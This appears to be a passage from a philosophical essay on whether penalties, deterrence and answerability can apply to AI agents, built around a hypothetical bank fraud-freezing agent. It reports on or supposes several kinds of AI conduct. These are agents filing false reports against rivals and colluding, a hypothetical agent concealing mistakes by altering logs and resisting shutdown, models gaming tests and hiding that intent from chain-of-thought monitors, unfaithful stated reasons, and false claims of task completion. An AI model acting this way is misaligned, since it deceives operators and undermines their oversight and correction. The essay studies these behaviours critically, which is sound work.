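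An agent built on a language model can also read the noticeboard. If it plans ahead and keeps a record of its conduct, the deterrence condition may apply to it even without a fear of death, because almost any goal that takes time to achieve gives an agent some reason to stay able to pursue it. For example, if its operators tell it to win as many votes as it can over 15 rounds, removal after the fifth round would set back its objective by taking away ten rounds of votes. Removal after the last round would take away none.

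Whether language models actually weigh such losses is an empirical matter. They don't reliably maximise anything, and the evidence so far is mixed.

### What happens when agents read about a penalty

Okamoto and colleagues tested Becker's account directly. They asked twelve language models, each acting as a purchasing assistant, to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. State regulation required a supplier with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400. When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time.

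The researchers then added that the state enforced the rule by random audit, that the company was unlikely to be caught, and that the fine was $2,400. Compliance fell in seven models. Gemini 3 Flash went from 100 per cent to 34 and Gemma 4 31B from 100 to 48, while five models stayed at 100. An unlikely fine of $2,400 can't outweigh a guaranteed saving of the same amount, so a model only minimising cost should have broken the rule. Becker's account doesn't explain why the models had complied when nobody had mentioned a fine. Okamoto and colleagues compare the fall in compliance with a study of day-care centres, where parents collected their children later once the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price.

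Even with heavier fines, not every model weighed the likely fine against the saving. In another condition, the audit was likely and the fine was $7,200, so breaking the rule would lose money on average if the chance of a fine exceeded one in three. Gemini 3 Flash complied only 18 per cent of the time, though the instructions in that condition also said that the rule was not mandatory.

The fine in these experiments fell on the company, and the models had no permissions or future tasks at risk. The results therefore show that predicted consequences for somebody else can change what a language model does. So we can't simply infer that a system had something to lose because a warning changed its behaviour.

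Another experiment changed only the apparent chance of detection. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) measured how often agents cheated on tasks, and some runs included a note that a human auditor reviewed every change to a file. Cheating fell overall, but by less than the threshold the researchers had registered in advance, and the fall was concentrated in one model, GPT-5.6. In a later extension, Kimi K3's cheating fell from 95 to 43 per cent. An agent that loses nothing by being caught should cheat just as often when detection is more likely. Training may have led Kimi K3 to treat being caught as a loss, or the note may simply have reminded it of what people wanted, and the figures are consistent with both explanations.

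On one theory, the reminder could itself be a sanction. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) defines a sanction as information from other people or agents that makes an act less likely than an alternative when it would otherwise have been more likely. For example, an actor is sensitive to sanctions if remembering that someone objected to a similar act makes it less inclined to act that way. The definition doesn't require *L*, so an agent with nothing to lose could respond to sanctions in this sense. It helps explain how norms might spread among language models, but a polite request would often satisfy it too, so it can't distinguish burdens that follow a judgment of fault from other ways of influencing an agent.

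Enforced penalties seem to affect what a system does more than a prohibition. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put language-model agents in charge of two competing firms that decide how much of several products to make and can raise their profits by quietly dividing the products between them. In one version, nobody governed the market. In another, the agents' instructions prohibited collusion. In a third, the agents could see a public list of rules and penalties, and software imposed the penalties when it found evidence of coordination. Each version ran 90 times. Severe collusion occurred in half of the ungoverned runs and in 5.6 per cent of the runs with enforcement, and the average score on the researchers' scale of collusion fell from 3.1 to 1.8. The written prohibition did not reliably reduce collusion.

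The software never rewrote an agent's decisions, so the agents themselves must have chosen differently. This is the best evidence here for something like deterrence. But the agents both read about the penalties and received them, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of expecting penalties from the effect of having already received them. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) also combined the two. It studied agents that bypass the intended workflow by doing one another favours, and it added a score penalty for harm along with repeated feedback. Some agents found safer ways to help, such as granting narrower permissions. Others stopped making changes at all, in one case even though the favour was harmless.

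People who design penalties for AI agents can't assume that what works on people will work on the agents. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared language-model agents with people in a public goods game, in which each player decides how many tokens to put into a common pot. In one version, players could then pay to punish one another. The option to punish raised people's contributions in the final round by about twelve tokens, but it lowered the agents' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on the size of the model.

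### Enforcement that the agents exploit

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested a more drastic sanction, removing agents from a competition. The agents competed over 15 rounds in one of three simulated settings, where they advertised products on social media, answered users' questions as rival chatbots, or caught fish from a shared lake. Their instructions included norms, such as a ban on deceptive advertising, and, for the advertisers and fishers, a warning that violations could lead to suspension or the loss of fishing rights. Any agent could report another. An agent that the system removed earned nothing in later rounds.

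An agent that was removed would miss out on the votes it could have won in later rounds. In the smallest advertising contest, 16 agents competed for the votes of 64 simulated users, so an agent could win at most four votes a round on average. An average agent removed after the fifth round would therefore miss out on up to 40 votes.

Half of the agents were compliant and half were "bad". In the main experiments, all of them ran on versions of one model, Qwen3-Next-80B. The researchers made some of the bad agents by training them on bad advice and insecure code, unrelated to advertising or fishing, and others by telling them to win at all costs. At first, the system removed every agent that anyone reported. The trained bad agents broke the norms more often than the compliant ones, and in the advertising and chatbot settings they also filed false reports against their rivals. One reasoned that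 "it's always good to eliminate competition". The system removed compliant agents almost as fast as bad ones. When Ye and Steinhardt repeated the experiment with another model, GPT-OSS-120B, false reports again made the system ineffective in those two settings.

False reports harm the innocent and also weaken deterrence, because they reduce the protection an agent gets from following the rule. Strictly, *q* should be the extra chance of a penalty that comes from breaking the rule. Suppose a violator has a 50 per cent chance of removal and a compliant agent has a 45 per cent chance. With a loss of 100 and a weight of 0.9, breaking the rule adds only 0.9 × 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 to the expected loss, which is less than a gain of 10.

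Ye and Steinhardt then tried four better ways of handling reports. They scored each by how well it removed violators while sparing compliant agents. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random. The table gives the scores for the specially trained bad agents.

| How the system handles reports | Advertising | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
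| Check each report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check, and remove anyone whose report fails the check | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Give less weight to reporters with a poor record | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| The same, with growing penalties for repeated false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Removing agents whose reports failed the check did worse than chance among the chatbots, because compliant agents sometimes make honest mistakes and a small checking model makes mistakes too. Keeping a record of each agent's reports works better. Every agent starts with a reputation of 2/3, which rises with accurate reports and falls with false ones. If the two kinds of report count equally, two accurate reports make up for each false one, so an agent can file 100 false reports in every 300 without falling below its starting reputation. Under a rule whose penalties grow, it could file only nine. That rule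 came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and bad agent that Ye and Steinhardt tried.

The simulations measured which agents each method removed, not whether the threat of removal made violations rarer. Some agents used false reports to get competitors removed, which shows that they understood what removal does. But the simulations did not test whether any agent obeyed a norm to avoid its own removal. Removed agents also could not return under another name.

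### Reputation when identity is cheap

In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model the missing possibility mathematically. An agent sells a service in a market where nobody has verified who controls it. Customers entrust more business to an agent with better ratings and a longer record. In each period, the agent can either work honestly for a fee, and spend effort on quality to improve its ratings, or steal a share of the money customers have entrusted to it. If it steals, it either keeps its name and a damaged reputation or starts again under a new name. The model assumes that the agent looks ahead and maximises its lifetime earnings.

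The main result is that reputation both disciplines and tempts. An agent with a good reputation has more future business to lose, but it also has more money in its hands to steal. Gatta and colleagues work out which effect wins in the simple case where reputation changes very slowly and the agent has posted no deposit. Temptation grows with reputation when

θ > *f*/(1 − β),

where θ is the share the agent can steal, *f* is its fee as a share of the business, and β is the weight it gives to the next period. In their numerical examples, the agent can steal 70 per cent and earns a fee of 6 per cent. Suppose a better reputation brings in another $100 of business per period. Stealing yields an extra $70 once, and honesty yields an extra $6 every period. If β is 0.9, the stream of fees is worth 6/0.1 = $60, so the better reputation makes theft more attractive. If β is 0.95, the fees are worth $120,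 and the better reputation helps to keep the agent honest.

In this model, the cost of a new identity, which was 5 in the earlier example, also includes the business an agent loses while it rebuilds its record. That loss may far exceed the registration fee. For an agent with an established reputation, being forced to start again from nothing is a harsher penalty than keeping the old name with worse ratings, and in the simulations theft was generally profitable in fewer situations under the harsher penalty. Replaceable identities undermine deterrence when the agent can return to valuable business quickly and cheaply.

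A market can also require a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats. The agent loses the deposit whatever name it uses, but the deposit ties up money that could have earned a return elsewhere. Gatta and colleagues find that, under their assumptions, if honesty is already a better choice than theft, a larger deposit never reverses that. They warn that the result might not hold if the deposit were so large that tying up the money cost more than the fees brought in.

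The model does not specify whether the agent or its controller makes the calculation. Gatta and colleagues refer to the agent "or the entity controlling it", and the same equations apply to both. They fit a human controller at least as well, because a developer who collects the fees and puts up the deposit plainly cares about next year's income. If the threat of losing the deposit leads the developer to deploy a more honest agent, the market has deterred the developer.

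### Giving an agent an address and something to lose

If AI agents lack a lasting identity and something to lose, the law could give them both. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that societies have always conferred personhood to solve practical problems, and that they can do so again without settling whether an AI system is conscious. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities, some of which an AI agent could receive without the others, for example "sanctionability without suffrage".

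Leibo and colleagues have in mind agents that persist and remember, as opposed to the models that power them. Their main case is an agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, there is no owner to sue, and if volunteers around the world wrote its code, there may be no identifiable developer either. They compare it with a ship, which can do enormous damage while its owner hides behind companies in another country. Maritime law therefore allows a court to arrest the vessel and sell it to pay a claim. A court could likewise seize the agent's operating capital or "arrest" its software.

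For this to work, the agent needs what they call an *address*, a stable way for others to identify it, communicate with it and make it bear consequences. The address could come from an official register or a cryptographic identity. For the deterrence condition, the address makes it harder for the agent to escape the loss by changing names, and the capital gives the court something to take. Other agents might need a different bundle. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 to establish what people owe the river.

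The comparison with ships is limited, because arresting a ship puts pressure on its owner, who wants it back. An ownerless agent has nobody behind it, so the threat of seizure could only influence the agent itself. Seizing its capital would still be worthwhile, because it would compensate the victims and might stop the agent from doing further harm. Whether it would deter the agent depends on how the agent works. The threat would not change the behavior of a program that pays its server bill by fixed rules, but an agent that plans how to keep itself running would have good reason to avoid the loss. DeBardeleben is worried about this second kind of agent.

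### Reasons to hide mistakes

DeBardeleben accepts that external penalties could influence an AI system that had a lasting interest in continuing to operate, but he doubts that anyone should build one. A system with a strong incentive to preserve itself might resist shutdown or conceal its defects to keep its authority.

This could happen with the earlier numbers. Suppose an agent has made an honest mistake, and that if its operators learn of it, there is a 90 per cent chance that the agent will lose its authority, which it values at 100. If it reports the mistake, its expected loss is 90. If it keeps quiet, there is a 50 per cent chance that the operators will find the mistake anyway, so its expected loss is 45 and it does better to say nothing. If it can also alter its logs so that the chance of discovery drops to 10 per cent, its expected loss is only 9. The systems we have now have nothing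 to lose, so they have no such reason to hide anything, which is a considerable advantage.

People have the same incentives, and institutions have found ways to weaken them. Competition authorities, for instance, treat cartel members leniently if they confess, and Idowu and colleagues include leniency among the human practices that might carry over to AI agents. If the bank reduced the penalty for mistakes that the agent reports itself from 100 to 30, the agent would report them, because it would lose 27 by reporting and 45 by staying silent. It would still have no reason to commit deliberate violations, because it would gain 10 and lose 27. Any reduced penalty between about 11 and 50 would encourage reporting while still deterring deliberate violations.

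But this works only while the agent can't do much to lower the chance of discovery. If it can cut that chance to 10 per cent without giving anything up, a deliberate violation gains it 10 against an expected penalty of 9, and no reduced penalty for reporting can both encourage honest reports and deter violations. DeBardeleben says that deterrence requires operators to impose sanctions reliably without giving the agent new reasons to evade control, and calls this a demanding condition. It becomes harder to meet as agents become more capable, because they are likely to be better at hiding things.

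Shutdown is the worst penalty to rely on, because an agent that would lose everything by it has a reason to interfere with the means of shutting it down, and its operators have no harsher penalty if they catch it trying. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite experiments that give this concern some support, in which models behaved well during evaluation while preserving a misaligned policy for other circumstances.

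The stake need not be so large. When the gain from a violation is 10 and the chance of detection is 0.5, the loss must exceed about 22 to deter it. If better monitoring raises the chance to 0.9, a loss of 13 is enough, and temporarily removing one tool might impose a loss of that size. Smaller penalties give the agent less reason to resist, but they don't remove the problem, because an agent with a long-term goal may value its continued operation even if no one meant to give it a stake in survival.

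### If agents come to have lasting goals and memory

DeBardeleben bases his argument partly on how current AI systems work. He says that most systems in use have no lasting preferences about themselves, and that a language model often retains nothing from one call to the next unless developers add a way to keep a record. He thinks such a record can make the model appear continuous, although the persistence belongs to the surrounding infrastructure.

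Where the record is stored seems less important than he suggests. The clerk's disciplinary record is in a filing cabinet, but it influences him because he takes into account how it affects what the bank will let him do. Ye and Steinhardt's agents likewise relied on outside software for the history of their last five rounds and a list of the agents the system had banned. An agent that used such a record to protect its future opportunities would meet the deterrence condition, even though the record was not in its parameters.

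If agents of that kind became common, the asymmetry would narrow, and DeBardeleben could no longer say that consequences never reach the component that acts. He could say that the agent still lacks a personal stake, but he would have to explain what "personal" adds. He means his argument not to depend on any view about consciousness, so the stake can't consist in dreading the loss. Whether a consequence must be felt to count is a separate dispute. His warning about evasion would still hold, and it would apply to more systems than it does today.

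Lasting goals would not necessarily give an agent a stake in its own survival, either. Suppose a future version of the bank's agent aims to stop as much fraud as possible. If the bank shuts it down and starts a copy with the same goal, the agent has lost very little by its own standards. If the replacement is better at catching fraud, the agent's goal even gives it a reason to welcome the shutdown. The bank could threaten such an agent only with something that lets more fraud through, which would harm the bank's customers.

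## Whether a system can give the reasons for what it did

The bank could also ask its agent why it froze the account, as it would ask the clerk. If the agent runs on a language model, it will reply, because such a model will generate reasons for almost anything. Whether those reasons count as an answer depends on what answering involves, and the philosophers who put answerability at the centre of moral responsibility disagree about that.

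### What Scanlon, Smith and Shoemaker require

Much of the debate goes back to *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), in which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon tied responsibility to judgment-sensitive attitudes. In a fully rational person, these attitudes come and go with her view of the reasons for them. Contempt is judgment-sensitive because it should fade when she learns that the man she despises did nothing wrong, whereas hunger doesn't go away because she decides she has no reason for it.

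Smith built on this, arguing that we are responsible for whatever reflects our evaluative judgments (our views of what counts in favour of what), because it makes sense to demand that we justify such things. This covers much besides deliberate action. If it never crossed the clerk's mind that a customer might have rent to pay, his failure to notice may reflect how little he thinks her troubles matter, and she can ask him to defend that. In *Deep Responsibility*, Smith says that to answer for something is to give one's justificatory reasons for it. Those reasons can be poor. *Answerability Without Answers* (2014) requires only that they "at least purport to justify", so a clerk who says he was three freezes short of his monthly target has answered, though not well.

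On Smith's view, the clerk need not have thought about his reasons at the time or remember them now. It is enough that he took something to justify the freeze and that we can reasonably expect him to defend it. His own account doesn't settle what his reasons were. Smith describes an employer who consciously holds egalitarian views but still treats a job applicant's race as a reason not to hire her. It makes sense to demand a justification for that, even if the employer would deny that race played a part.

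Shoemaker's standard is higher, since he requires the clerk to be able to recognise the reasons for ringing the customer first. Talbert notes that this can have odd results, because a clerk who can't see a customer's trouble as any sort of reason isn't answerable for ignoring it, though we may still despise him. Smith also takes Shoemaker to require that people be aware of the judgments behind their attitudes and endorse them, which she thinks is too strict.

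They disagree, for instance, about a mother who still loves her son after learning that he is a serial killer and coming to think him worthless. Shoemaker says that her love reflects on her, but that asking her to justify it is pointless because she has no justifying reasons to offer. Smith replies that a mother who had given the baby up for adoption at birth would hardly feel the same. Smith takes this to suggest that the love rests on the years mother and son spent together, which the mother treats as a reason. She admits that she can't prove this, and that more examples won't settle it.

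Smith notes that by 2008 Scanlon no longer thought that moral criticism carried even an implicit demand for justification. In *Morality and Responsibility*, Scanlon (2025) recommends first deciding which moral reaction is in question, then asking what would make it appropriate. This is useful in the bank's case, because a bank that stops relying on its agent is reacting differently from a customer who resents the agent, and there is no reason to expect the same conditions for both. The bank can reasonably stop relying on the agent even if the agent has never answered for anything.

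### What the agent would have to answer for

The bank's fraud model doesn't meet Smith's condition. Its score estimates how likely fraud is, not whether stopping a fraud is worth leaving a customer without money for a weekend. The bank settled that question when it put the cost of a wrongful freeze at $4,000 and the cost of a missed fraud at $1,000, so the evaluative judgment behind the freeze belongs to whichever manager chose those figures. Shoemaker's question, why the agent didn't ring the customer first, is also one for a manager to answer, because somebody limited the agent to freezing the account or leaving it alone.

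This is harder to say of a language model that decides for itself when to act. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiments, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano had implicit thresholds of about 53 and 91 per cent. If the reviewer is always right, the lower threshold fits a task where an error is about 2.1 times as bad as a referral, and the higher one fits a task where it is about 11 times as bad. No manager had chosen either of these very different ratios.

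This doesn't show that the models made evaluative judgments, since a thermostat also behaves as though it preferred 20 degrees. But a language model, unlike a thermostat, can at least produce a reply when asked why it treated an error as only twice as bad as a referral.

Some philosophers doubt that answerability is about reasons. *Answerability without reasons* argues that when we treat people as answerable, we are mainly concerned with practical standards, and that we are open to criticism because of our complex capacities for carrying things out as well as our capacity to deliberate. On this view, an agent that makes plans and carries them out would come closer to answerability than a fraud score does. However, the customer wants to know why she couldn't pay her rent, and hearing that the agent had fallen below a standard wouldn't tell her much.

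### A log, an explanation, a justification and a change of mind

Someone who asks why the bank froze the account may want any of four things, and whoever answers can easily give one in place of another.

A log records what happened, for example that at 4.12 on Thursday afternoon the model returned a score of 0.86, above the threshold of 0.80, and the agent sent the instruction to freeze.

A *causal explanation* identifies what made an outcome happen. Suppose the bank's engineers rerun the model with one detail changed at a time. They find that the score would have been 0.58 if the customer had moved her savings a week before paying her rent instead of an hour before, so the timing made the difference. We can explain floods and engine failures in the same way, even though they have no justification.

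A *justification* gives reasons in favour of what was done. At a score of 0.86, the expected cost of freezing the account was 0.14 × $4,000 = $560, and the expected cost of leaving it alone was 0.86 × $1,000 = $860, so freezing was the better choice on the bank's figures. If a wrongful freeze really costs $19,000, the expected cost of freezing was $2,660 and the justification fails, though the log and the causal explanation are still true.

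A good justification may not be the reason someone acted. A clerk who froze the account out of spite could learn this arithmetic before his hearing and recite it. He would have justified the freeze without telling the hearing why he did it. Answerability concerns the reasons one acted on, so the bank needs a justification that is also part of the causal explanation.

The last of the four is a *revision of judgment* after a challenge. Suppose the customer tells the clerk that her rent was due on Friday and that nobody at the bank answers the phone at weekends. If he accepts her point, he will apply it to cases she never mentioned. He will ring a shopkeeper before freezing the account she uses to pay her staff. He will also see when the point doesn't apply, such as when a customer has plenty of money in a second account.

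Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that practical reasons generally support a conclusion unless some further fact removes that support, and that no rule can list all such facts in advance. In their example, a researcher may decline unsolicited media requests, but loses that permission if the journalist turns out to be an old collaborator. A threshold of 0.95 doesn't take such facts into account, so the agent will still freeze a tenant's account the day before her rent is due if her score is 0.96.

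### Raising a threshold without asking why

A bank can raise its threshold for freezing accounts without anyone answering for past freezes. Suppose a manager sees in a monthly spreadsheet that complaints about freezes have risen from 12 to 31, and she raises the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95. That may be a sensible decision, but she hasn't opened a log, looked for a cause, or asked anyone to justify a freeze, and no judgment about any particular customer has changed.

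Now suppose the bank uses a language model agent to decide on freezes, and questions it before restricting it. The agent says it treated the transfer as suspicious because it couldn't see that the customer paid the same landlord every month. An investigator confirms that the agent had no access to her payment history, so the bank gives it that history and leaves its permissions unchanged. The agent's statement has affected how the bank treats it, whereas a customer's complaint about the fraud model could not have led the model to give a statement of its own.

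But a crash report can have the same effect. If the report points to a missing file, the engineers will restore the file and leave the program running. So the agent's statement can be useful to the bank without the two exchanging reasons. In a diagnosis, the statement is evidence of a fault, and inspecting the system would serve the engineers just as well if it gave them the same information. In an exchange of reasons, the bank also asks whether the agent's reason was good enough to act on. It tells the agent why it thinks not, and is ready to drop the criticism if the agent has the better argument.

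If the bank restricted the agent after such an exchange, it would be acting on a criticism that the agent had a chance to rebut, as in a disciplinary hearing. The new threshold might be 0.95, as in the manager's case, but the bank's grounds for it would be of a different kind, because the manager's decision involved no such chance. The exchange would be a sham, though, if the agent's stated reasons had nothing to do with what it did, or if no argument about them could change what it did next.

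### Whether language models' stated reasons are the real ones

Many language models now write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it reports the considerations that affected the answer. The usual test is to add or change one consideration, see whether the answer changes, and then look for that consideration in the chain of thought. Baum and colleagues similarly say that a system *tracks* a reason if its behaviour would have been different had the reason been different.

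Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, it had evidently used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39 per cent. Claude's explanations were on average longer when they left out the hint than when they mentioned it, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions.

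The same researchers also trained models in six settings where a planted hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned the reward. The models learned to exploit the hint in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in five of the settings they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time. A bank that relied on the written reasoning there would have found plausible arguments for wrong answers and almost no mention of the hint that led to them.

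Written reasoning can still be informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for instance by making a program exit before the tests could fail. A second model caught about 95 per cent of the cheating when it could read the first model's reasoning, and about 60 per cent when it saw only the actions and outputs. The researchers then penalised the first model in training whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote down that it intended to. Operators who restrict or retrain a system because of the reasons it gives may therefore get more acceptable reasons from it without changing what it does.

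*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's account of its reasoning with what happened inside it. The paper traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the units and carrying the one, as schoolchildren learn to do. That explanation correctly justifies the answer, 95, as anyone can check, but it misdescribes how the model reached it.

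Models may sometimes have access to their own internal states. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found the pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a concept, added it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the most favourable setting, and it almost never reported a concept when none had been injected. These reports are more than guesses, but they are too unreliable for a bank to base a hearing on.

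In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually answered that it had not. But if he had also injected the matching concept into its earlier activity, it was more likely to answer that the word was intended, and it sometimes made up a reason for choosing it. The model's answers therefore seem to have been based partly on its earlier states and partly on plausible invention.

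Anthropic and DeepSeek have since replaced most of these models, so the rates may not hold for the agents that banks use now. Results from 2026 are mixed. When Ye and Steinhardt's agents filed false reports against their rivals, the motive was visible in one agent's reasoning. But DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's retrained model sometimes used invented figures in its written calculations. Such a calculation may faithfully show how the model reached its decision, but if one of the numbers is invented, the customer still has no justification.

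Baum and colleagues cite two further findings that bear on answerability. Shapira and colleagues tried to provoke failures in live agents and catalogued eleven kinds. In one, agents reported completing a task when the state of the system showed they hadn't, so such agents can't be relied on even to log what they did. Kilov and colleagues found that language models did well on ethical stories that supplied the relevant facts neatly, but struggled when they had to pick those facts out from a lot of irrelevant detail. A customer's account history looks much more like the cases where the models struggled.

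The bank should treat a stated reason as a hypothesis. Suppose the agent says it froze the account because the landlord was a new payee. The engineers can take 200 similar cases and run each one twice, once with a new payee and once with an established one. If the agent freezes 120 accounts when the payee is new and 118 when the payee is established, then having a new payee made almost no difference.

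### People invent reasons too

A defender of the agent may point out that the clerk would do no better in some of these tests. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pair on the far right was chosen by 40 per cent of them, and the pair on the far left by only 12 per cent. When asked for their reasons, the shoppers talked about the stockings, and none mentioned the position. When the experimenters suggested it, nearly all denied that it had made any difference.

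Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. In the rest, they explained a choice they hadn't made, and sometimes cited details that only the rejected face had. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, though the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any.

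The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and his colleagues saw something similar in patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the halves of the brain. They showed one patient a snow scene, which reached only the half that doesn't control speech, and a chicken's claw, which reached only the half that does. The patient's left hand pointed to a picture of a shovel, which matched the snow. The half that controls speech hadn't received the snow scene, and the patient explained that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

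The *parity objection* is that we still hold people answerable despite these experiments, so we can't rule out AI systems on the ground that they invent their reasons. This is a good objection to any view that makes accurate introspection a condition of answerability, but it has less force against Smith, who never required it. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt claims that people mostly reach moral judgments by quick intuition and find the arguments afterwards. Smith replies that an intuition may itself embody an evaluative judgment, in which case the person is answerable for it even if he came up with his defence of it later. If she is right, the clerk can have had reasons even if he misreports them. For the agent, we don't yet know whether the states that produced the freeze include anything that counts as a judgment about reasons.

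Another reply to the parity objection is that people's stated reasons bind them later, whatever produced those reasons. If the clerk tells the hearing that he froze the account because the payee was new, his manager can ask about the new payee he let through on Tuesday. He must then find a relevant difference, admit that Tuesday was a mistake, or give up the reason. So a made-up reason can come to govern what a person does. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) used the same sleight of hand on people's answers to a political questionnaire. Participants who accepted a reversed answer as their own shifted their views towards it, and the shift was still measurable a week later. It was larger when the researchers had asked them to argue for the answer.

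The reply shouldn't idealise people, however. In *How Can We Answer for Answerability?*, Tierney cites research in which objecting to people's views or asking for their reasons did little to change their beliefs. She complains that defenders of answerability have been vague about how anyone successfully holds a person answerable. A hearing can still bind a stubborn clerk, because his manager has his statement on file and can insist that he act on it, but then the manager is partly responsible for the consistency between what the clerk said and what he does.

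A bank could do the same for an agent by storing its statement about new payees and showing it the statement before each decision. If the agent then froze 120 accounts when their payees were new, but only 20 of those same accounts when their payees were established, the reason it gave would be guiding its decisions. The bank keeps the clerk's record too, so its keeping the agent's doesn't seem to be a good objection.

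We should next test whether the agent can tell a good challenge from a bad one. People tend to hold on to their reasons too long, but language models have often given way too easily, apologising for correct answers when a user merely expressed doubt. Suppose the investigator tells the agent in one run that it overlooked the customer's rent, and in another that it overlooked the fact that her name begins with M. If the agent promises to do better both times, it hasn't revised its judgment in either case. An agent that accepted the first point, dismissed the second and applied the first to the shopkeeper's wages would meet most of what we ask of the clerk in this respect. Baum and colleagues warn that conversation is not guaranteed to change an agent's underlying dispositions, so the bank would have to check what the agent does afterwards as well as what it says.

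### Letting people answer with the system's help

Perhaps the agent doesn't need to be answerable if it can help someone else to answer. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2020) argued that responsibility is a relation between those who act and those affected by their actions, and that the people who use AI are the ones who act, so they owe reasons to the people affected. He concluded that we should want explainable systems mainly so that users can give those reasons. For example, an employee who can't find out why the agent froze an account can't explain it to the customer.

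Baum, Mantel and colleagues argued in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that closing a responsibility gap often requires a person who is directly responsible for each decision a system supports, and that she can't be responsible without knowing enough about what she is deciding. They were especially interested in cases where she and the system disagree. Suppose the bank's agent only advises, and recommends a freeze that an employee thinks unnecessary. If she sees only a score of 0.86, she can defer to it or ignore it, but she can't say much to defend either choice. If the system shows her that the savings arrived an hour before a large payment to a new payee, she can ring the customer to ask about it, and then give her own reasons for whatever she decides.

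An unfaithful explanation would do less damage here than at a hearing for the agent, because the employee is answering for her own decision and can check whether the payee is new and whether that justifies a freeze. But if the score was really high because of the customer's postcode, a plausible remark about the payee would hide that from her and help her defend a discriminatory decision in good faith. She would probably never find out from individual cases, because each would come with a respectable reason.

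This arrangement also needs a person for every decision, and a bank uses an automatic agent to avoid that. Baum and colleagues start their 2026 account of anticipatory oversight from this difficulty. They imagine a research-group leader, the *principal*, whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. She can't approve each message without losing the benefit of the agent. Reviewing the agent's actions isn't enough on its own either, because each action may be defensible while the pattern isn't. For example, over a week the agent declines several meetings, each for a good reason, and most of the people it turns away are her students. She would never have chosen that pattern, and she couldn't detect it from any single refusal.

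They propose that the principal give her reasons before the agent acts. She writes a *normative agenda*, which sets out the purposes of the delegation, the limits of the agent's authority, the considerations it should weigh, and when it must hand a case back to her. Afterwards she compares the agent's actions with the agenda and revises the agenda. If a student complains, the principal must answer for the agenda and for her supervision of the agent. She may justify the refusals, or concede that the agenda was flawed but show that she couldn't reasonably have foreseen the flaw. If she can do neither, she is open to blame.

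Baum and colleagues call this *strict* answerability because the principal owes an answer even if she did nothing wrong. Shoemaker would object that people are answerable only if they had the opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and she had no such opportunity if nobody could have foreseen the harm. Baum and colleagues adopt their co-author Maximilian Kiener's reply that she had the opportunity earlier, when she could take precautions against that type of harm, since taking precautions is already a way of responding to the reasons against it. This is convincing as long as the type of harm isn't too broad. A bank can take precautions against wrongful freezes in general, but if the type is "harm to customers", the bank will be answerable for almost anything.

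On this account, the student is also owed an answer when nobody can reconstruct how the agent weighed her request. This is better than waiting for perfectly faithful explanations, but the answer may explain why the principal thought it reasonable to let an agent turn people away, rather than why the agent turned her away. The bank's customer might find such an answer adequate if the bank can show that it had considered rent. Baum and colleagues don't want principals to rely on such general answers. They require a system to keep enough material about each action for people to compare that action with the agenda, and they say operators should postpone deployment if current technology can't provide this.

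The account also better describes what happens when the bank raises its threshold for a good reason. If the customer's complaint persuades a manager that a wrongful freeze costs far more than $4,000, the manager is the one who has revised a judgment after a challenge. Baum and colleagues would still consider 0.95 an inadequate statement of her new view, because they want the agenda to preserve the considerations behind a rule. A successor who finds only 0.95 in the settings won't know that the threshold has anything to do with rent, or that the bank could safely lower it for customers who have another account to pay from.

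## Whether improving later behaviour is enough to count as accountability

The customer with the frozen account may not care whether the agent can explain itself, as long as it doesn't freeze her account again. If the new threshold prevents that, perhaps the bank has held the agent to account in the only way that matters. Much human blame and punishment also aims at better conduct. The best argument for calling restrictions a form of accountability is probably that they can improve a system's behaviour regardless of what is going on inside it.

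### Moral agents that are not responsible

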